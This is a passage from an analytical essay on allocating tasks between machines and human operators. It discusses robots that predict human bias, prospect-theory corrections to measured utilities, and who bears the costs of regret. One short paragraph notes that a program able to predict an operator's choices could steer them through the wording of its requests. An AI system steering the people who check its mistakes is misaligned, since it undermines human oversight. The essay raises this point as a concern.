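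The other studies involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people built towers with the arm and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the arm used the noisily rational model, it reached for cups that suited the unstable tower, got in people's way and had to change its plan. With the prospect-theory model, the team finished significantly sooner and participants rated the work as more efficient. The arm also travelled a shorter distance, although the reported t-statistic of 2.24 is just short of significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Participants' preference for working with this robot was not significant at that level either.

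The prediction results in the driving and online studies are weaker than they look, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which favours the model with more parameters. A further experiment avoided this problem by fitting both models to the paths that 17 people took through one maze and testing the models on another. The prospect-theory model again predicted better.

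The robot also needs data from the task itself. With the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, prospect theory would value the unstable tower at about 15.7 and the stable one at about 14.0, and so wrongly predict that people prefer the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues did not make this calculation; they fitted the parameters to their participants' choices.

The laboratory study is small, but it measured teamwork with real people, and it supports predicting human bias rather than copying it. The arm worked faster because it predicted which cups its partner would probably take, without itself favoring safe towers.

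Robots may not need a theory of bias to get some of this benefit. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a computer game in which ten people each played 24 rounds with a robot, trying to get several devices into good condition. One version of the robot expected only a few high-quality human actions, and it got stuck in a loop when a player made a mistake and had to go back to the toolbox. Two other versions allowed for more varied behaviour. When asked which version they felt comfortable with, six players chose one of these two, four chose the other, and none chose the version that got stuck.

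Prediction also helps when a program uses people's answers as evidence. Geng, Brahma and colleagues (2020), in *Prospect Theoretic Utility Based Human Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, model a person who reports an event when the evidence passes a threshold. They derive the average threshold from prospect theory and let the threshold vary randomly around that average because people are inconsistent. The program that combines the reports adjusts its rule to fit each person.

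For example, suppose one cell in ten holds an object. A scout who fears missing one reports an object in 95% of the cells that hold one and 40% of those that don't, so about 21% of these reports are right. For a second scout, with rates of 80% and 10%, about 47% are right. The program should give the second scout's reports of an object more weight, and neither scout has to change. Geng and colleagues support their method with numerical results rather than an experiment on people.

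Yao, Nanko and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Resource Allocation for Human-Autonomy Teaming under Coupled Constraints*, build prediction into the allocation itself. Yue Wang, who proposed regret-based allocation in 2015, is a co-author. The machines choose their own workloads to minimise the total cost for machines and people, within shared limits such as money, labour or required output. They can't choose the people's workloads, but each person has a response function that predicts how much work they will do based on how much the machines around them do.

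Suppose a robot and a person must together make 100 parts, and the person makes 60 − r/2 parts when the robot makes r. A planner who expects 40 parts from the person will have the robot make 60. The person then makes only 30, and the team falls 10 short. A planner who knows the response function will have the robot make 80, and the person will make the other 20. The function matters because each extra part from the robot adds only half a part to the total. This example is not from Yao and colleagues.

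In this method, each machine needs information only from its neighbours. A software proxy for each person passes on that person's predicted response, so no central planner needs complete information. The person's bias affects what the team can achieve but doesn't change its goal.

Yao and colleagues assume that the response functions are known, and have not yet measured one. They suggest training a neural network on the person's subjective utilities, which regret theory or prospect theory could shape, and leave human experiments to future work. They show that the method still works if an inaccurate estimate gradually approaches the true function, but their tests are simulations. The proof also requires smooth, convex functions, which excludes a person who copes with a growing workload up to a point and then suddenly gives up.

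In the case with p = 0.9, the allocator has something to predict only if the operator can step in uninvited. Suppose stepping in costs 7, because it interrupts other work, while a scheduled request costs 5. If the operator steps in on a share s of such items, leaving an item with the machine costs 3(1 − s) + 7s = 3 + 4s on average. This exceeds 5 when s is above one half, so the allocator should then send the item to the operator. Predicting what the operator will do can therefore lead to the same decision as copying the operator's bias, but the designer can check the reason for it by counting how often the operator steps in.

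A program that can predict a person's choices may also be able to steer them, for instance through the wording of its requests, as de Souza and colleagues hoped. If the operator is there to catch the system's mistakes, such steering would weaken that check.

### Correcting for the bias

To measure how good or bad an outcome is for someone, decision analysts may ask them what probability would make a gamble as attractive as having that outcome for sure. For example, a patient might say that living with an illness is as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory gives life with the illness a utility of 0.9. Analysts can also fix the probability and ask for the equivalent sure outcome. The two methods should give the same utility but often give different ones.

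Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, point out that analysts use expected utility theory both to calculate the best decision and to interpret people's answers. They keep it for the calculation but use prospect theory for the interpretation. Suppose the patient takes life with the illness, which has utility U, as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. If the patient finds the two options equally good,

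w(0.9) × (1 − U) = λ × w(0.1) × U,

where λ is loss aversion and w can differ between gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, w(0.9) is about 0.71 for gains, w(0.1) is about 0.17 for losses, and λ is 2.25. U is then about 0.65 instead of 0.9. The patient demanded a high chance of success partly because they overweighted the risk of death and disliked losses, and not only because the illness was mild. The analyst would use 0.65 to calculate which treatment is best.

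Bleichrodt and colleagues report an experiment in which this kind of correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. They recommend the formulas when the analyst cannot correct the biases with the person in an interactive session.

An allocator that uses the expected-value rule can need the same correction, because human bias can enter through L. Suppose a designer asks an operator at what reliability checking the machine's answer stops being worth a cost of 5. An operator with the squared regret function, for whom an error has a cost of 30, will say about 96%. If the designer interprets this answer by expected value, they will conclude that L is 130. The allocator will then request help at a cost of up to 13 on an item with p = 0.9, which is more than the regret rule would allow. Interpreting the answer with the operator's actual regret function recovers L = 30.

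Correcting for bias with prospect theory may be less useful when the person can make mistakes. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five ways of measuring utilities with 65 economics students. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when one of the two options was certain, but not when both were risky. Giving the decision to a person who never errs is a certain option. If the person sometimes errs, both options are risky, and expected utility may be good enough for interpreting the answers.

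Correcting bias also requires knowing which part of an answer is bias. As the earlier analysis of referrals showed, a utility curve without regret can produce the same choices as the regret rule. On that curve, a cost of 5 is only about 4% as bad as a cost of 30. If the operator really feels that way about costs, sending the item to the person is right by the operator's own standards, and the correction overrides a preference they actually hold.

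*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, co-written by Robert Sugden, a founder of regret theory, takes this objection further. It argues that attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen without errors assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there may be no such agent. When someone's preferences form a cycle, for instance, no single ranking fits them all. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that correction doesn't need an inner agent if it is based on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on how the person reasons. On this view, a designer could show the operator that their choices cost 500 per 100 items, while the machine's would average 300, and ask whether they still want to make them.

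### Who pays for regret and who bears the error

For the item with p = 0.9, L = 30 and x = 5, the three policies give the following advice.

| Policy | Advice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Send it to the person | An operator with a straight or concave regret function |
| Prediction | Leave it with the machine | An operator who would step in on more than half of such items, at a cost of 7 |
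| Correction | Leave it with the machine | Evidence that an error costs more than 50 |

A defender of copying can reply that an operator who keeps regretting a missed object is worse off, even if the decision was sensible. Azaria and colleagues chose not to judge their advice by how much money people won, because people care how what they have compares with what they could have had.

The expected-value rule can include that cost. If the operator's regret over a machine error is equivalent to a cost of R, the machine's answer costs 0.1 × (30 + R) on average. Sending the item to the person is worthwhile if R is above 20, or two thirds of the cost of the error itself. If the operator also regrets each unnecessary check by an amount equivalent to a cost of 1, R must be above 29. If the operator regrets only the errors they discover, and discovers half of them, R must be above 40, even with no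 regret over unnecessary checks. Measuring R would show whether regret is large enough to matter, but R can't be taken from Jiang and Wang's regret function, which describes choices and not how people feel afterwards.

How much the operator's regret should count also depends on who pays the extra 2. A programmer who checks an agent's command uses their own time to protect their own files. If they want to spend time worth 5 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 30, that is their decision, much like buying insurance. Azaria and colleagues' participants were in a similar position because they kept their own winnings. In a company, the employer usually pays for both the operator's time and the machine's errors. The operator's regret then costs the employer an average of 200 per 100 items, which the employer may reasonably prefer to spend on better cameras or a second operator.

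In a search for survivors, the person who bears the loss of 30 may be someone waiting for rescue. That person would gladly have the operator check, since the operator does the work. But copying the operator's regret does not reliably protect them. At p = 0.1 and x = 23, help would avoid an average loss of 27, yet under the squared regret rule the allocator doesn't ask for it. This spares the operator a check that might prove unnecessary, but leaves the survivor with a 90% chance of bearing the machine's error. Raising L does protect the survivor, because a larger loss from error makes the allocator more willing to ask for help at every p below 1.
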